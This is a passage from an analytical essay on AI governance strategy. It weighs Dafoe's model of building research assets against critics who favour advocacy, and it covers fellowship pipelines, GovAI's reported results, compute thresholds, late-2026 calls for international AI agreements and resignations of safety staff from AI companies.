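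The more serious objection was that trained people might speed up the development of dangerous AI. One commenter suggested that earlier capacity building had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and, if so, could have done more harm than good. The reply was that anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also credit the same efforts with creating a movement that takes catastrophic risk seriously. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure either effect. A commenter from MATS reported that, among its alumni, eight worked in safety for every one who worked on making AI more capable. That ratio is reassuring about where most alumni go, but one influential company founder could have more effect than many ordinary researchers.

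Chris Clay argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 that the talent pipeline is designed too heavily to produce researchers, even though leaders in the field also want managers, policy experts and people who can deal with the media. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, Clay knew of only three for other kinds of work, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. People who might excel in government therefore have to prove themselves at research first or may never get in. Employers treat a research fellowship as evidence of commitment, which gives former researchers an advantage even for management jobs.

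Clay based this on about 30 hours of research and conversations, and admitted data were scarce. An experienced recruiter objected that a technical person can learn to manage, while a manager without technical understanding may never learn to set good priorities. The objection is convincing for roles that involve leading a research team, but less so for running a press office or persuading a legislator.

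Clay and Bergal largely agree that the field needs more people outside research posts. Clay's argument is harder to reconcile with Dafoe's advice to concentrate on good research, because it suggests that fellowships may already be turning away people who would make better advisers than researchers.

Better records of what participants do afterwards would help settle the matter. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but MATS is prestigious and may place people better than most programmes. Little is known about how many participants in other technical fellowships stay in the field, and working in AI safety may not lead to better decisions about AI.

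## Whether the assets reach and improve decisions

### Decisions under competition

Even a chief executive who fully trusts an adviser may have no option that would help much. A company that slows down on good advice may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. If the worst dangers of AI are structural in Dafoe's sense, improving decisions, the second stage of the asset-decision model, can do little to reduce them.

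Dafoe's later interview with 80,000 Hours contains a possible answer. He said that in crises and other pivotal moments, much depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room. At other times, competition narrows people's choices to varying degrees. His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account, Japan was able to do without firearms for roughly two centuries partly because it was an island and hard to invade. The arrangement collapsed after American steamships arrived in 1853 and demonstrated their cannon.

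A decision that gives up some competitive advantage can last while rivals are weak or distant. The leading AI companies have no such protection from one another. If Dafoe is right about races, an adviser inside one company would be least able to help when the race is closest.

His claim about pivotal moments also needs some caution. He told the same interviewer that scholars who study technology up close tend to conclude that individuals matter, while those who study long trends tend to conclude that structure matters. Histories of crises look at events up close, so they may make the individuals involved seem more important than they were.

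A better answer is that some decisions change the competition itself. *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, a piece on GovAI's website, describes much work in the field as preparation for a "constitutional moment", an opportunity to create lasting institutions that shape later decisions. Such institutions could address a problem described in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), where GovAI's researchers raised concerns about safety policies that let a company lower its safeguards because of a competitor's release. An adviser might persuade one company to drop such a clause, but the competitive pressure would remain. A regulator could relieve it by requiring the same safeguards of every company.

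This saves the model but lowers the expected impact of research, because joint decisions are rare and require several parties to agree. If an adviser had a 20% chance of persuading one government, and a colleague had an independent 20% chance of persuading another, they would have only a 4% chance of persuading both. That chance is higher if one government's agreement encourages the other, but it can also be lower, as in the negotiations of 1946.

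### GovAI's account of its results

GovAI has the most direct record of the model in use. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, Dafoe cited the essay's argument about uncertainty when presenting the centre's work. According to the *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI's mission was to "help institutions make better AI governance decisions", which nearly restates the model's second stage. GovAI pursues this mission by producing analysis and training people.

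GovAI says several initiatives drew on its research or expertise in 2024, including the first authoritative international report on AI risks, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies' frameworks for keeping risks from their models acceptable. Markus Anderljung helped draft the EU code as a vice-chair. GovAI also lent staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

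GovAI's three-month fellowship took 36 people in 2024 and 81 in 2025, although the director's introduction to the later report gives 74 for 2025. Former fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. About 60% of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In an earlier survey, respondents estimated, on average, that the programme had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%.

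GovAI reports these results itself, to readers who include its donors. They are reasonable evidence that its assets reach institutions, but showing that a decision improved would also require knowing what the institution would have decided without GovAI and whether the difference was for the better. The alumni figures also don't show what would have happened without GovAI. It received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025, more than 200 for each place, and anyone selected from that pool would probably have found a good job anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative than asking alumni to estimate their own impact.

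Dafoe makes a similar point about technical safety work. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe suggested that without these researchers, commercial demand might have led to the method perhaps two years later. An adviser who only brings a decision forward by two years has done something useful, but much less than one who secures a decision nobody else would have made.

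The effect of some written products on decisions would be easier to test. In December 2025 GovAI's Luca Righetti published an estimate of how AI might affect bioterrorism. He assumed that AI helped with planning attacks and raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Eleven outside reviewers reached similar central estimates, with high uncertainty. A company could use this figure to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and an outsider could compare the company's threshold before and after the estimate was published.

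### Compute thresholds

The governance of computing power, or compute, shows how hard it is to trace a written idea into law. GovAI researchers contributed to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, which GovAI calls the first major report on the subject. Governments can control chips much more easily than data or algorithms, because they can detect and count chips and deny people access to them, and because very few companies make the most advanced ones.

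Legislators have adopted part of this idea. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. But the EU's negotiators had settled on their threshold by December 2023, two months before the report by Sastry and colleagues appeared, so that report can't have caused the decision. Earlier papers and conversations may have contributed to it.

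The threshold's adoption does not show that it was a good decision. It gives regulators a number they can check before anyone has tested a model, but it counts only the compute used in training. Developers have also learned to improve results by letting models use more compute while they answer, and GovAI has since studied what this means for governance. Sastry and colleagues themselves warned that badly designed compute rules could harm privacy and concentrate power. The case is fairly good evidence that an idea from this field can become law, but weaker evidence that research caused the law or that the law reduces risk.

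### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe thinks most governance research has little chance of getting even that far. He directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy organisation in Washington that most of the large AI safety funders had declined to support. *An Activist View of AI Governance* (Green-Lowe, 2025), a series of seven posts that opens with an appeal for donations, argues that the field wrongly prioritises research over advocacy. In his view, AI companies release unsafe products because their executives gain most of the profit and glory of an early release and bear little of the harm, and better knowledge will not change those incentives. He thinks advocates must persuade governments to change them, and he counted fewer than 60 people doing so full-time in the United States.

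He got the number by sorting staff at relevant organisations by job title, using the organisations' public websites and some information from LinkedIn. He counted managers and support staff partly towards each side. This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and organisations devoted to recruitment, and he made quick judgements about who worked on AI governance at all. He did not publish the list of names, so others would have to repeat the count to check it. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, but counting all ten as advocates would still leave about three researchers per advocate.

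Green-Lowe objects to this ratio partly because the value of support work depends on how many people it supports. For example, a surveyor who is very useful to a crew of a thousand builders would be nearly useless to a crew of one. He also places research several steps from the goal. Governments make rules, advocates persuade governments, drafters write bills for the advocates, commentators improve the bills, and theorists supply ideas to the commentators. He thinks most papers in the field are the work of commentators and theorists.

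The analogy is imperfect, since a surveyor can serve only one site at a time, while any number of advocates in any country can use the same paper. But this advantage matters only if someone uses the paper. Green-Lowe expresses the value of the field's work as roughly *Q* × *P*, the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If *Q* were proportional to the number of researchers and *P* to the number of advocates, a simplification he does not make, dividing his 258 people equally between the two roles would raise the product by about 48%. His recommendation to have more advocates than researchers requires a further reason, such as a stock of good ideas that nobody has promoted.

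Green-Lowe believes such a stock exists and lists eleven "orphaned" policies. One comes from GovAI, which proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity. According to Green-Lowe, nobody had drafted the clause a company would need to add to its charter. Another is monitoring large computing clusters. Researchers had described possible inspections but had not settled who would carry them out or what the penalties would be. He acknowledged that a bill in Congress would require location checks on export-controlled chips, but thought many details were still missing.

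Green-Lowe answers the main claim of Dafoe's model, though he does not name the model in making this case. He accepts that research can give the field credibility, build connections with experts and prepare it for a time when it has more power, but he thinks these benefits are smaller than those of having one more advocate visit congressional offices. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

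His own experience supports part of Dafoe's account. When CAIP drafted a model bill, it had to decide which government department should house the new regulator. Its staff learned from employees of NIST, the US standards agency, that the agency did not want to enforce safety rules. Dafoe values this kind of practical knowledge in an adviser, and CAIP acquired it by drafting and lobbying.

### Political will

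In mid-2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, made a similar argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), with more evidence from Europe and international bodies. He also cites 3.6 researchers per advocate, but he takes the number from Green-Lowe, so it isn't independent confirmation of that figure. He would prefer between one and three advocates per researcher. He too has a stake in the answer, which he discloses, and he does not mention Dafoe.

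Segerie estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He guessed that at least a third of the people he met at international forums did not know that serious people considered it a major problem. He searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the string "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

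The word search was too narrow. A commenter who had an AI model read every submission found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or similar dangers. Segerie then reread a smaller set and found about nine that discussed extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Even the corrected figures only measure what organisations chose to write in their submissions, which may differ from what they believe, and they are little evidence about the officials who received them. The post has more direct evidence about access. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

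Awareness has been growing in the United States, where Segerie counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Some officials may have heard the argument and rejected it. According to Segerie, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks people in global policy circles often regard talk of very powerful AI as impolite or as an American imperial idea. More conversations would help inform officials who haven't heard the argument, but might do little to reduce distrust.

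The evidence that advocacy works resembles GovAI's evidence about research. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. Segerie credits one ControlAI employee with setting off parliamentary hearings in Canada. These are impressive results for small teams, but signatures and hearings don't show that decisions improved, and the organisations are again reporting on themselves or their allies.

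### How much of the criticism the model can absorb

Dafoe could accept much of this without giving up his two stages. Segerie wants to create a shared perception of risks among policymakers, and Dafoe already lists such a perception as an asset. Research organisations also supply advocates with staff. For example, GovAI names the French Center for AI Safety among the places its 2024 fellows went. The dispute is therefore largely about the mix of assets, and the critics have a fair point because they emphasise one that Dafoe neglects in his field building model.

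His footnote on written answers to clear and urgent problems supports Green-Lowe's advice to draft bills and charter clauses, but it doesn't address hiring people to promote them.

The assets can also conflict. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials would otherwise dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA eventually declined to sign. The other groups put their credibility ahead of a shared perception of risk, and Dafoe counts both as assets. Segerie concedes that an organisation known for advocacy may be excluded from policy discussions, and suggests that some groups should work inside institutions while others speak bluntly from outside.

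Advocacy can do harm. In the *Q* × *P* formula, *Q* is negative when the policy is harmful, so more power makes the outcome worse. One reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that advocates who worked with the Biden administration had made a fairly neutral subject partisan. Green-Lowe doubted that Republican opposition would last, but agreed that pursuing an executive order with the support of only one party had been careless. He recommends that advocates endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Richard Ngo, whom Segerie cites, has warned that raising alarm without concrete proposals can encourage people to race or to found new AI companies.

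Segerie replies that concrete proposals now exist and that inaction is more dangerous than a flawed law. The second point depends heavily on how likely one thinks disaster is. He relies partly on estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does today, and at 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to about 19%, which lowers the estimated relative reduction in risk from 84% to 58%. Both sets of estimates favour an agreement, but someone who thinks the risk is much lower to begin with would worry more about locking in a bad rule.

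Green-Lowe and Segerie argue persuasively for moving some people from abstract research into drafting and advocacy, but they don't establish how many. Counting job titles can reveal an imbalance, but the best ratio depends on what one more person would add on each side, which neither measured.

### The calls for agreement in late 2026

Political leaders have begun to call for international agreements on AI. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will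 use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

These calls largely meet the footnote's condition, because they set deadlines and diplomats will need a text. The problem is less clear, since "control" could mean anything from a person approving each military strike to a ban on systems that improve themselves. Someone who can define the term and explain how an inspector would verify compliance should be unusually valuable over the next year. A finished draft would help, as the consultants' report did in 1946, and so would an adviser who could revise it overnight when a delegation objects.

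The timing supports Dafoe's argument for preparing early, because a person starting now would have little time to become that adviser. It also supports his critics, because a government that does not see the danger has no reason to accept inspections, even if the plan for them is well drafted.

### Experts who leave

Several insiders have concluded that they can do more good elsewhere. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (described in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*). By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows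 down when necessary. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

These departures count against the assumption that competent, well-motivated people with access can improve decisions. Robinson had expertise and a senior role in the relevant work. Dafoe, by contrast, chose to join DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that an adviser should also consider whether a company's leaders are wise, competent and aware of the stakes, and that he thought highly of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. On that view, the value of an inside expert depends heavily on the company.

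A few resignations don't establish how much influence insiders have, because people who lose arguments have more reason to leave, and those who win may be unable to discuss it in public. Resigning can also be a way of using an asset. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's warning, which carried weight partly because Coxon had worked at Anthropic. A few months earlier, Segerie had suggested that employees could pressure their chief executives by dissenting on the record or resigning publicly.

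But an employee can resign only once, and after that has no part in the company's safety decisions. If everyone who shared Bengio's concerns followed his advice, the companies would lose the people most likely to object, though regulators would gain informed witnesses. The witnesses' knowledge would also become outdated quickly, because they would no longer see the newest models or attend meetings about them.
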